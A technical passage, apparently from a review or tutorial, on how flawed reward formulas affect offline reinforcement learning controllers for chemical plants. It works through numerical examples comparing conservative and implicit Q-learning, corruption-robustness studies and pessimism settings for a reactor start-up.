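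Reward errors can also make extrapolation errors worse. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a feedback loop in value training. Because neural networks are smooth, raising the value estimate of a logged action also raises the estimates of similar unlogged actions, and the maximum over actions carries these higher estimates into the training targets. A reward formula that overrates settings near the edge of the logged range could start this loop, because it raises the critic's estimates next to unlogged settings.

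### Where each kind of method reads the reward

Model-free methods, such as conservative and implicit Q-learning, learn values directly from the logged rows, so they use rewards only for actions in the log. Model-based methods first learn to predict the plant's next state, then train the policy on simulated runs. They also need a reward for every simulated state, either from the formula or from a fitted reward model. In the control experiments of Dann and colleagues, for example, the learned simulator outputs a reward with each predicted next state.

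For the reactor, the formula of Chan and colleagues still gives about 24 points at 365 K, but no logged run got that hot, so a model-free critic would have to extrapolate from cooler rows. A model-based learner that simulated an excursion to 365 K would apply the formula there and give the policy those 24 points. Model-based learning can therefore expose the policy to flaws in parts of the formula that the log never reaches, while model-free learning can only extend the flaws already in the logged rewards.

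Dann and colleagues bound the two errors of a model-based learner together. The error in a policy's predicted value is at most

1/(1 − γ) × average of [|reward error| + γR/(2(1 − γ)) × D],

where R is the largest possible reward, D is the summed absolute difference between the predicted and real probabilities of each next state, and the average again runs over the policy's own visits. The prediction of the next state carries an extra factor because a wrong next state affects all the rewards that follow. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, that factor is 49.5. Putting 0.1% of the probability on the wrong next states makes D equal to 0.002, which counts about as much as a reward error of 0.1 on every step. In a model-based project, then, a reward formula that looks like the larger problem may not be.

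### Direction and distance

An invented case shows how the errors compound. In the log, the coolant setting varied by up to 4 K on either side of its usual value, and the controller may raise it as much as 20 K above that value. Each extra kelvin yields product worth 0.5 and causes wear that costs 0.75. The reward formula includes the product but omits the wear, so the proxy reward rises by 0.5 per kelvin while the true reward falls by 0.25. For simplicity, only one step counts, and both rewards are zero at the usual setting.

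| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 K, cold edge of the log | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Usual setting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +4 K, hot edge of the log | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| +20 K, limit of the controller | +10 | −5 | 15 |

A critic that fits a straight line to the logged rows will extend it to +20 K, and the learner will choose that setting. The line slopes upward because the reward formula omits wear. If wear were included, the line would slope downward and the learner would run the reactor colder. The learner goes as far as +20 K because the critic extrapolates, and nothing in the log shows that the line should stop rising at +4 K.

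If pessimism stops the policy at the edge of the log, it removes 12 of the 15 points of reward error and cuts the true loss from 5 to 1. The engineer gets this substantial benefit without having to know that the formula omits wear. But the policy still moves the plant in the wrong direction from its usual setting, leaving it worse off than without the controller.

The table assumes that the straight line is correct, so the critic predicts the proxy reward perfectly and the entire gap of 15 is reward error. A real plant might behave differently so far from its usual range. Suppose the product spoils at +20 K, so that the true reward is −30 and the formula would give −15. The critic still predicts +10, which now splits into

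10 = −30 + 15 + 25,

with 15 from the omitted wear and 25 from extrapolation.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that critics almost always gave their highest value estimates to actions at the boundary of the permitted range, although actions in the datasets averaged around 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size. This happened even with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals and should limit the growth of value estimates. According to the paper, rising estimates along a single action dimension can be enough to select an unintended action. A power plant with 30 to 50 controls has many dimensions along which this could happen.

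Some reward errors still lead the learner to the right choice. If the formula's wear penalty were 1 per kelvin instead of 0.75, the proxy reward would fall by 0.5 per kelvin, and within the log the learner would still correctly choose the cold edge. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones for language models trained by policy gradient, a method that gradually makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A beneficial error might give a low score to a mediocre output on which training would otherwise stall.

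One of their benign cases does not carry over to plant logs. They prove that a wrong reward for an output with very low initial probability has a negligible effect over a limited period of training, because each output's influence on training scales with its probability. Maximising over a critic does not weight actions by their probability. The operators never used +20 K, so its probability under the behaviour policy was zero, but the learner still chose it.

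### The regret identity

Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the learned one. Let V_e(π) be the expected discounted sum of reward errors when policy π runs the plant. A policy's proxy return is its true return plus V_e, and substituting this for both policies gives

true regret = proxy regret + V_e(learned policy) − V_e(best policy).

Here "best" means best by the true reward. Proxy regret compares the best policy and the learned policy by the proxy reward, and it can be negative because the learned policy may score higher on the proxy.

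In the coolant example, the best logged setting is −4 K, and a cautious learner picks +4 K. The proxy regret is −2 − 2 = −4, so the learner appears to beat the best setting by 4 points. The V_e terms are 3 and −3, and their difference adds 6 to the regret. The true regret is −4 + 6 = 2, which matches the difference between the true rewards of +1 and −1.

A similar rule applies to the critic's own errors. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) splits a learned policy's shortfall into the critic's errors along the learned policy's path, which it calls spurious correlation, the critic's errors along the best policy's path, and an optimisation error. The learned policy and the critic's errors come from the same data, so the learner tends to end up with a policy whose value the critic overestimates. Reward exploitation works the same way, except that the errors are in the reward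 formula.

Pessimism controls the spurious correlation by lowering estimates until they are unlikely to exceed the proxy value. The remaining shortfall comes mostly from uncertainty about the best policy. According to *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, controlling the spurious correlation is the key to reducing the shortfall. No equivalent method exists for V_e(learned policy), because the log contains no information for calculating how much to lower each estimate.

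The standard guarantees have the same gap. Jiang and Xie show that a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy the log covers, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n records, if the critic is flexible enough. The rewards in a plant log are proxy rewards, so this result puts an upper bound on the proxy regret. A log 100 times longer would cut that bound to a tenth but leave the two V_e terms unchanged.

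### How coverage limits the reward error

Coverage does put some limit on V_e, although an indirect one. Let μ be the share of the log that each state and action takes up, and d the share of the new policy's discounted visits. The chi-squared divergence χ²(d‖μ) measures how far d departs from μ. It is the average of (d/μ)² over the log, minus 1, so it is 0 when the two match and infinite when the policy visits anything the log lacks. The bound is

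average |reward error| under d ≤ √[(1 + χ²(d‖μ)) × average squared reward error under μ].

The proof starts by weighting each logged row by d/μ. This converts the log's frequencies into the policy's, so the left side is the log's average of (d/μ) × |reward error|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of d/μ is 1 + χ², which gives the result. Dividing the right side by 1 − γ gives a limit on the size of V_e. Jiang and Xie mention the same average square as a measure of coverage, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality in their main theorem.

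Suppose the formula overrates one action by 1 and is right about everything else, and that this action makes up 1% of the log. The average squared error in the log is then 0.01. For a policy that takes the action 10% of the time, 1 + χ² ≈ 1.82, so the bound is about 0.13, while the actual average error is 0.10. For a policy that always takes the action, 1 + χ² = 100, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual error.

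An engineer who has computed the log's effective sample size for a candidate controller can use it to estimate this factor, because the effective sample size is approximately n/(1 + χ²). If a log of 10,000 rows has an effective sample size of 100, then 1 + χ² is about 100, and the average reward error under the new controller could be up to ten times the root-mean-square error in the log.

The other factor, the average squared reward error in the log, is harder to estimate because nobody fully observes the true reward. Experienced operators could score a random sample of rows, and the engineer could compare their scores with the formula's. But the sample can miss a rare error. In the example above, 200 random rows have a 13% chance of including no instance of the overrated action, and the formula would then appear perfect.

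The bound depends on which states a policy visits as well as which actions it chooses in them. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each moment, the controller gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the small reductions accumulate and blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A plant controller could likewise stay within a degree of the operators' settings at every step and still bring the plant to a condition that the operators never allowed. The χ² of the visits would then be large or infinite, even though a comparison of the actions alone would show little difference.

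### When a correlated proxy is enough

The bound limits how wrong the proxy can be, but the owners want to know whether the new controller is an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues give a condition for this. Their theorem applies when the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the states and actions of a reference policy, which here can be the plant's behaviour policy. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy, and let G be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward. Then

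gain in average true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [G − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

The requirement is strict. For a given χ², the largest possible proxy gain G is √χ². With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, G must exceed 0.6 out of a possible 1 before the theorem guarantees any improvement. With ρ = 0.3, it must exceed 0.95. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement for any policy, even though some policy improves both rewards.

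A high correlation between the two rewards proves little by itself. In the coolant example they move in opposite directions, so the correlation is −1 and the theorem does not apply. In a real log, though, many other things would also affect both rewards. Suppose feed quality and equipment trouble move both rewards together with a standard deviation of 3, and the coolant setting varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 K. The correlation across the whole log is then 0.88. An engineer would probably be pleased with that figure, but each kelvin of coolant change that raises the proxy reward still lowers the true reward.

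The theorem does not falsely guarantee an improvement in this case. If the settings follow a bell curve and a new policy raises them all by 1 K, the proxy gain is 0.16 standard deviations and the square-root term is 0.25, so the guaranteed gain is negative. The engineer would see this only by doing the full calculation. To find the fault itself, the engineer would have to compare the two rewards across coolant settings while holding the other conditions fixed.

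### Three settings and one penalty

The simplest form of pessimism subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger when fewer records support the estimate. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* why such a penalty is necessary even when the logged rewards are correct. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If an inferior action appears in the log only once, with a reward of 1, its average is 1 and it looks like the best choice. If ten inferior actions are logged once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one has an average of 1.

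One remedy for overestimation is to choose the action with the highest lower confidence bound. An action's bound is its average logged reward minus a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for that action. An invented one-step table shows how this works with a flawed reward. The proxy reward for setting B omits a cost of 3, and nobody has tried setting C.

| Setting | Records | True reward | Proxy reward or estimate |
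|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 95 | 8 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 14 |

The learner subtracts c/√n from the last column, where c sets the strength of the pessimism and n is treated as at least 1. Like a neural network, the learner uses a guessed value for C in place of data. Rashidinejad and colleagues, whose rewards range from 0 to 1, instead give an unlogged action an estimate of 0 and the full penalty of 1.

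| Strength c | A | B | C | Choice | True reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | C | 2 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 9.0 | B | 8 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 8.9 | −6.0 | A | 10 |

Moderate pessimism raises the true reward from 2 to 8 by ruling out the untested setting, but the learner still chooses B because of the error in the reward formula. Strong pessimism leads it to choose A, and someone who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that pessimism had corrected the reward.

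The learner prefers A at c = 20 only because A has more records, not because the penalty has corrected the reward error. If the plant later runs B more often, the learner will choose B again once B has 145 records, 50 more than it started with. At 900 records, the same number as A, B scores 10.3. Once B has at least as many records as A, no value of c will make the learner prefer A. Swapping the true rewards of A and B would also leave every score and choice unchanged, because the penalty depends on the record counts and not on the true rewards.

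The usual proof that lower bounds are safe fails here. Jiang and Xie's version assumes that the chosen action's true value is at least its lower bound. At c = 5, B's lower bound is 10.5, which is valid for its proxy reward of 11 but higher than its true reward of 8.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty within every Bellman update, so the penalty accumulates over many steps as the errors do. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 on each step lowers a policy's value by 10, which is enough to cancel a recurring reward error of 0.1. But the penalty applies to any poorly covered action, including improvements that the formula scores correctly.

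New data can therefore make the outcome worse when the reward is flawed. The factory-scheduling experiments in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* are consistent with this. The broad coverage of random data had been an advantage in those experiments, but that advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers broke the link between the reward and the real objective.

The best argument for strong pessimism is that the record counts may contain information about the true reward. According to Rashidinejad and colleagues, as the penalty's weight grows without limit, their method picks the action with the most records. If the operators used A 900 times because they had seen what B does to the pumps, copying them accounts for pump wear that the reward formula omits. But the 900 records are no evidence about wear if the operators used A because the shift handbook lists it first.

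## What conservative and implicit Q-learning do with a flawed reward

A penalty based on record counts works for a table of three settings, but not for raw sensor readings, which almost never repeat. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning are practical algorithms that don't need counts. The original experiments on both algorithms used simulated tasks with correct rewards.

The same three settings illustrate what the algorithms do with an incorrect reward. Setting A has 900 records and is correctly scored at 10. Setting B has 95 records and is scored at 11, but is actually worth 8. Setting C does not appear in the logs, and its value is guessed at 14 but is actually 2.

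### The conservative loss

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the usual Bellman targets and add a term to the critic's training loss. In each state, the critic minimises

α × (average Q under μ − average Q under π_β) + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

Here π_β is the behaviour policy, estimated from how often each action appears in the log, and μ is now a distribution that favours actions to which the critic currently assigns high values. The loss therefore lowers the critic's estimates for those actions, raises them for logged actions, and fits the critic to the targets. The number α sets the strength of the first two effects.

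In the most common version, μ weights each action in proportion to exp(Q). With estimates of 10, 11 and 14, setting C gets 94% of the weight and therefore nearly all the downward pressure. No logged row pushes its estimate back up, so in a table the estimate would keep falling throughout training. In a neural network, C shares parameters with similar logged actions, which limits the fall.

Conservative Q-learning reduces extrapolation error as intended. On data from an expert controller of a hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for logged actions with its highest estimate among randomly drawn ones. With an older method that restricted only the policy, the random actions had the higher estimate, and the gap grew during training. With conservative Q-learning, the logged actions generally had the higher estimates. Its performance advantage over other methods was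 largest on data that mixed several behaviour policies, as plant logs do. On a mixture of random and expert records of a walking robot, it scored 91 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and no other method scored above 3.

### Where setting B loses its lead

If the critic can set each action's estimate independently, the loss has an exact minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = target − α × (μ(a)/π_β(a) − 1).

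An action's estimated value falls if μ chooses it more often than it appears in the log, and rises if μ chooses it less often. Suppose training has already ruled out C, and μ is uniform over A and B. A makes up 90.5% of the log's actions and B makes up 9.5%. The bracket is then −0.45 for A and 4.24 for B, so A's estimate rises by 0.45α and B's falls by 4.24α. B's one-point lead disappears once α exceeds 1/4.68, or about 0.21.

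| α | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 11.00 | B | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10.04 | 10.58 | B | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10.22 | 8.88 | A | 10 |
| 1 | 10.45 | 6.76 | A | 10 |

The threshold is the same with the exponential weights, because they are equal when the two estimates tie.

This calculation does not include the cost of 3. If the log held A and B equally often, μ/π_β would be 1 for both settings, both penalties would be zero, and B would win by 11 to 10 at every α. Exponential weights would narrow B's lead in that case but never reverse it. Even in the original log, the protection depends on how often the operators chose B. At α = 0.5, B would regain the lead with 213 or more records to A's 900. With the original log and an α above 0.21, conservative Q-learning would also reject B if B were really worth 11 and therefore an improvement on A.

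### What the lower bound covers

The word "conservative" refers to a guarantee Kumar and colleagues prove, that if μ equals the learned policy and α is large enough to cover sampling error, the policy's average Q-value is no higher than its actual value. The guarantee does not extend to individual actions, and A's estimate is above 10 at every positive α in the table. They accept this because a simpler loss, without the term that raises the Q-values of logged actions, bounds every action's estimate but underestimates policies more severely.

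In a plant, the "actual value" in the theorem is the proxy value. With α = 0.5, a policy that chooses A and B half the time each has a conservative estimate of 9.55, which is below its proxy value of 10.5 but above its true value of 9. An owner who relied on the lower bound would therefore still expect too much. The estimate falls below 9 only if α is at least 0.79, and an engineer can't calculate that threshold without knowing the omitted cost.

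A second guarantee concerns improvement over the operators. Conservative Q-learning maximises the return in a model built from the logged rows, minus α times the chi-squared divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy is at most a small margin worse than the behaviour policy, and often better. The returns of both policies are again calculated from the logged reward.

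In the example, let p be the share of decisions on which the policy chooses B. The policy maximises

10 + p − α(p − 0.095)²/0.086,

and the best share is p = 0.095 + 0.043/α, up to a limit of 1. This gives 18% at α = 0.5 and 14% at α = 1. No finite α brings the share down to the operators' 9.5%, because the penalty is quadratic and a small shift towards B costs almost nothing. By the proxy reward, this policy always improves on the operators. By the true reward, it is always slightly worse. A controller that takes only the top-rated action can thus abandon B completely at the same α at which a policy that mixes actions uses it more than the operators did.

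More data weakens the accidental protection. The α needed to cover sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an engineer who had justified α = 0.5 by sampling error could justify 0.05 with a log 100 times longer. B would then rank first again. Under the theory, less pessimism is needed as the critic's predictions of the proxy reward become more reliable, whether or not the proxy reward is right.

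Recent work still aims to reduce the method's excess pessimism. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) replace the one-step Bellman target with a multi-step one that uses more of each logged run. This moves the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's value. Kim and Oh also prove that the learned policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, which here is the operators' control of the plant. If the reward formula omits wear, this comparison omits it too.

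### How implicit Q-learning avoids unlogged actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces a method that never evaluates unlogged actions during training. The method fits a critic Q(s, a), a state value V(s) and a policy.

The state value summarises the Q-values of the logged actions in a state. Let u = Q(s, a) − V(s) for a logged action. The loss is

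τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative.

The V that minimises this loss is called the τ-expectile. At τ = 0.5 it is the average. Raising τ above 0.5 penalises V more for lying below a good action's value than for lying above a poor one's, so V moves up towards the value of the best action. For A and B, V is 10.10 at τ = 0.5, 10.20 at 0.7, 10.49 at 0.9 and 10.91 at 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1. In this example that value is 11, and the guess of 14 for C is not used in the calculation.

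The critic then learns from the target

r + γV(s').

This backup is in-sample, meaning it takes the value of the next state only from logged actions. The critic uses an ordinary squared loss, which averages over the randomness in transitions. Kostrikov and colleagues considered applying the expectile directly to these targets, but a high target may come from a lucky transition rather than a good action.

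The last step extracts a policy by weighted imitation. The policy learns to copy each logged action, with weight

exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

Q − V is called the advantage. The inverse temperature β is unrelated to the subscript in π_β. The policy copies the log when β = 0, and when β is large it copies almost only the logged actions with the highest Q-values.

### Copying the moves that the proxy flatters

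V depends only on the state, so normalizing the weights into probabilities cancels it. In each state, the new policy therefore chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ) times that action's frequency in the log for that state.

| β | Share of B | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 10.10 | 9.81 |
| 1 | 22% | 10.22 | 9.55 |
| 2 | 44% | 10.44 | 9.12 |
| 3 | 68% | 10.68 | 8.64 |

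The policy never selects C, so implicit Q-learning has removed the extrapolation error. But every increase in β raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the policy exploits the flawed reward using only actions that operators had taken. For any positive β, the policy chooses B at least as often as the operators did.

The same β can produce a cautious or an aggressive policy depending on the units of the reward. If the plant recorded the rewards in units ten times larger, B's lead would be 0.1 instead of 1, and β = 3 would give B a share of only 12%. Kostrikov and colleagues used β = 3 for walking robots after dividing the rewards by the difference in return between the best and worst runs. A plant that copies their β without their scaling may get a very different policy. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that leaving out reward normalisation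 cut the method's total return by 17.2%, and that setting τ too high cut it by 16.2%.

An engineer can also miss the growing share of B, because many controllers take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. In the example, A remains the most probable action until β reaches 2.25. At β = 2, B's share has already risen to 44%, but such a controller would still choose A every time and earn the full true reward of 10, so a trial would show no sign of the flaw. Another 27 records of B would make the controller choose B every time.

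When settings are continuous, the policy can bring back a little of the risk that the critic avoided. Suppose A is a coolant temperature of 342 K and B is 350 K. A policy that outputs a single number and trains on weighted squared error will output the weighted average, which at β = 3 is about 347 K. Operators may never have used 347 K, in which case the critic never evaluated it, but the policy would still apply it to the plant.

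### What the expectile adds over many steps

τ has no effect on B's share when there is one step, but it matters when one decision leads to another. Kostrikov and colleagues show this in a small U-shaped maze, using one logged run that goes straight to the goal and 99 that move at random. A method that evaluates only the average logged behaviour produced values that fell quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. Implicit Q-learning with τ = 0.95 recovered values close to the optimal ones.

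Implicit Q-learning is appealing largely because it can combine good stretches of different runs, which is known as stitching. On six mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored a total of 378, compared with 304 for conservative Q-learning and 125 for a method that evaluated only the logged behaviour.

Stitching can also combine overrated moves. If fifty start-ups each contain one move that causes heavy wear, all at different stages, the controller can learn to make all fifty moves in a single run, which would cause far more wear than any run in the operators' records.

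Suppose the choice between A and B recurs every half-hour without affecting later states, and γ = 0.9. At τ = 0.5, V is about 101, while the operators' average behaviour is truly worth 98. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 110, the proxy value of always choosing B, but that policy is truly worth 80. The reward error in the value grows from 3 to 30 without any extrapolation.

A higher τ can also make the controller steer the plant toward states where the formula is wrong. For example, an earlier decision might lead either to the state with A and B or to another state, where operators have only used one setting and the formula correctly scores it at 10.3. At τ = 0.7, the critic values the state with A and B at 10.20, so the controller chooses the other state. At τ = 0.9, that value rises to 10.49, and the controller chooses the state with A and B. If the policy there uses β = 3, the plant earns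 a true reward of 8.64 instead of 10.3.

Conservative Q-learning lowers its estimate of B's value because B is rare in the log. In implicit Q-learning, the limit of the expectile as τ approaches 1 depends on whether B appears in the log, not on how often. The closer τ is to 1, the less the operators' reluctance to use B lowers the estimated value of states where B is available.

### Random and systematic reward errors

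Some reward errors do less damage than an omitted cost. An error is random if it averages to zero over repeated records of the same state and action, like the error of a noisy but unbiased flow meter. An error is systematic if it consistently raises or consistently lowers the reward for a given state and action. Omitting wear is a systematic error because B causes wear every time.

Both algorithms fit the critic with a squared loss, so the critic estimates averages and random errors tend to cancel. If noise with a standard deviation of 3 affects B's reward, the average has a standard error of about 0.3 over 95 records and about 0.03 over 9,500. More records don't reduce the error from the omitted cost, which stays at 3.

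An error that multiplies every reward by the same positive factor is systematic but fairly harmless, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. It does change the effective strength of α and β, which retuning can correct.

### The corruption experiments

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, tested how well the two algorithms perform when trained on corrupted data. They corrupted 30% of the rows in records of three simulated robots, altering either the states, actions, rewards or next states. They trained each algorithm on this data, then measured its performance in the undamaged simulator with the correct reward, averaging over four training runs.

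With random corruption, implicit Q-learning averaged 43.6 and conservative Q-learning 35.5, on the scale where 100 is expert performance. With adversarial corruption, meant to do as much harm as possible, they averaged 33.1 and 26.6. Imitating the log scored only 23.7 under random corruption, but that was just 0.4% below its clean-data score. Yang and colleagues concluded that implicit Q-learning is remarkably resilient, although it lost 31% of its clean-data score under random corruption and 46% under adversarial corruption.

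These averages cover all four kinds of corruption, and a plant's flawed reward formula resembles only one of them. When only the rewards were randomly corrupted, the two methods were close: implicit Q-learning averaged 59.1 and conservative Q-learning 57.6. Under adversarial reward corruption, the averages were 57.8 and 38.3, but most of that difference came from one robot, on which conservative Q-learning did badly under every kind of adversarial corruption.

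The way the rewards were corrupted explains much of the resilience. In both the random and adversarial versions, the best action under the correct reward is still the best on average. For the random version, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen rewards with numbers drawn uniformly between −30 and 30. They used this wide range because earlier work had found that small random errors did little harm. The replacements average zero, so the expected logged reward is 0.7 times the correct reward, r. For the adversarial version, they reversed the sign of the chosen rewards but still chose the rows at random, so the expected logged reward is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r.

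Their tests with larger corruption support this explanation. Doubling the range of the random replacements leaves the average at 0.7r. Implicit Q-learning's score fell only from 65 to 56 on the walking robot and from 70 to 62 on the hopping robot. Doubling the size of the reversed rewards cuts the average to 0.1r, which leaves almost none of the correct signal. Implicit Q-learning's score fell from 74 to 23 on the walking robot and from 57 to 25 on the hopping robot, and conservative Q-learning's scores fell to similar levels.

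Random reward errors can also do serious harm when informative rewards are rare. Yang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the rewards in mazes where the robot earns a reward only at the goal. Implicit Q-learning then scored 12 and 8 in the two medium-sized mazes and about 1 in the two large ones. When they corrupted the actions instead, it scored 64 and 66 in the medium-sized mazes and 33 and 34 in the large ones. A plant whose reward depends mostly on an occasional quality failure may resemble these mazes more than the walking robots.

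### Why this resilience does not extend to an omitted cost

Whether reward errors depend on the action matters more than how many rewards are wrong. The correct rewards for A and B are 10 and 8. Yang and colleagues' adversarial corruption would lower their averages to 4 and 3.2, and A would still have the higher average. Omitting the cost makes the rewards 10 and 11, so B has the higher reward, even though only the 95 rows for B are wrong. Those rows are 9.5% of the log, compared with 30% in the experiments.

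Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss that corruption causes in implicit Q-learning. The bound is proportional to √(ζ/N), where N is the number of rows and ζ is the total corruption across them. The loss approaches zero as the log grows if ζ grows more slowly than N, which they call a mild assumption. This assumption is reasonable for an occasional faulty reading, but not for an omitted cost. Every new day of operation adds rewards with the same omission, so ζ grows in proportion to N and the bound never shrinks. Corruption of a fixed 30% of rows also violates the assumption. The bound depends only on the size of each error, so it cannot reflect the cancellation that probably helped in the experiments.

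Yang and colleagues removed parts of implicit Q-learning one at a time under mixed corruption to find out which part makes it resilient. Removing the expectile lowered the score. When they kept the expectile but let the policy maximise the critic directly instead of copying logged actions, the score fell almost to zero, below plain imitation. They concluded that the resilience comes mainly from the weighted imitation.

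In a plant, a low β would therefore preserve much of any caution the operators had about B. But the imitation weights come from the proxy reward, so raising β preserves less of that caution.

### Repairs that look for unusual data

Yang and colleagues also built Robust IQL, which averaged 60.0 under random corruption and 56.2 under adversarial corruption. It replaces the critic's squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, reducing the influence of outliers. It also trains several critics and uses a low quantile of their estimates, because these estimates tend to differ more on corrupted rows.

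An omitted cost produces neither outliers nor disagreement. B's logged reward is 11 every time, and every critic in the group will learn 11.

The Huber loss could even create a systematic error where none existed. Suppose the reward formula did include pump damage, and the 95 records of B consisted of 94 rewards of 11 and one failure that cost 285. A squared loss would give the correct average reward of 8, but a loss that strongly discounts outliers would give an estimate close to 11. Before using such a loss, an engineer should check whether the extreme rewards are faulty readings or real accidents.

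In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) found that both implicit Q-learning and Robust IQL still did poorly when the corruption affected observations or several elements at once. They trained the value model to find parameters that could change slightly with little effect on the loss. This raised implicit Q-learning's average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. None of their main tests corrupted the rewards alone.

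Xu and Chen also describe competing methods that give less weight to rows on which an ensemble of models disagrees, or which contradict a learned model of the system. They point out that corrupted data may not always stand out in these ways. Rewards that omit wear are an example, since they are all consistent with one another.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that continue learning on the live system after offline training. Data corruption, especially of rewards, left implicit Q-learning's policy with heavy tails, meaning that it gave small probabilities to many poor actions. These tails have little effect in tests where the controller always takes its most probable action, but they matter once it starts to explore, because it then draws from them. The paper's correction makes such draws less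 likely and improved performance by about 13.6%. However, it uses the critic's estimates to identify poor actions, so if the reward omits wear, it will not identify a wear-heavy action as poor.

### Choosing between the two methods

The example gives a fairly clear picture of what each method can remove and what it leaves in place.

| Problem | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
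| C, unlogged and overestimated | Training lowers the estimate; α sets how strongly | Neither the critic's targets nor the policy uses it |
| B, overrated and rare | Loses its lead once α exceeds 0.21 | Share rises from 9.5% as β increases |
| B, overrated and as common as A | Wins at every α | Share of 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3 |
| Random reward noise | Shrinks with more records | Shrinks with more records |
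| Overrated moves at later steps | α penalises them if they are rare | A higher τ gives them more influence |

Of the two methods, only conservative Q-learning can push an overrated action below its rank in the logged rewards, and only when the action is rare. It is the better choice if operators rarely take such actions because they learned to avoid them. If the actions are rare because nobody thought of them, its penalty on rare actions discards the improvements the project was meant to find. Implicit Q-learning changes more gradually with β, so an engineer can raise β in small steps and watch which logged moves gain weight. If experienced operators dislike those moves, the reward formula probably needs checking before β is raised further.

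Neither algorithm has a setting for wear alone. Durkin and colleagues similarly criticize standard offline methods for combining performance, safety and smooth operation in a single policy network, which makes the three hard to tune separately. Their controller has one term for the critic's estimate, one for distance from the logged data, and one for abrupt changes in the settings. It scored higher than implicit Q-learning on the reward formulas for both a reactor start-up and grade changes on a paper machine. An engineer who suspects that the formula undercounts valve wear can give more weight to the term for abrupt changes without altering the other two.

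## Setting the strength of pessimism in a reactor start-up

A controller with a separate term for each concern needs a weight for each term, and its success can depend heavily on one of those weights. On the simulated polymerisation reactor, Chan and colleagues varied κ, the weight on their controller's penalty for uncertain predictions. Most start-ups ended in thermal runaway with κ at zero, and all succeeded with κ at 3. They also recorded how much the controller moved the coolant temperature, which their reward formula ignores, so their results give some evidence about the flawed reward as well as the critic's errors.

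### What the reward counts in a start-up

The 100 logged start-ups scored between 5,752 and 12,327 points, with a median of 11,017. In any run that ends on target, the progress term adds about 5,000 points, because the errors at intermediate steps cancel out. The other term adds 50 points for each half-hour on target, or 10,000 over a whole run. No controller can score the full 15,000, because the polymer takes hours to form. Good controllers differ mainly in how quickly they reach the target.

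Under this formula, a coolant move lowers the reward only if it changes the reactor's own temperature, and even then only slightly. The heat-transfer figures that Durkin and colleagues give for the reactor imply that a 4 K step in the coolant temperature shifts the contents by about 1.5 K in half an hour, ignoring the reaction and the flow through the vessel. An error of 1.5 K lowers that step's reward by less than 1%.

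Temperature errors reduce the reward only slightly because the reward formula divides each error by its target, which is 350 K for temperature and 100 kg per cubic metre for polymer. A 2 K error therefore reduces the reward as much as a polymer error of 0.57 kg per cubic metre, which is roughly the noise in the polymer measurement.

### Choosing an action by μ − κσ

Chan and colleagues call their method HOFLON-sGP. Its critic predicts the discounted reward from taking one action and then running the plant as the logged controllers did. Every half-hour the controller searches for the settings that maximise

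μ − κσ − λ₂ × (change in the settings)²,

where μ is the predicted return, σ is its uncertainty, and each setting runs from 0 to 1 across its permitted range. The last term is a small penalty on moves, with λ₂ = 0.0042.

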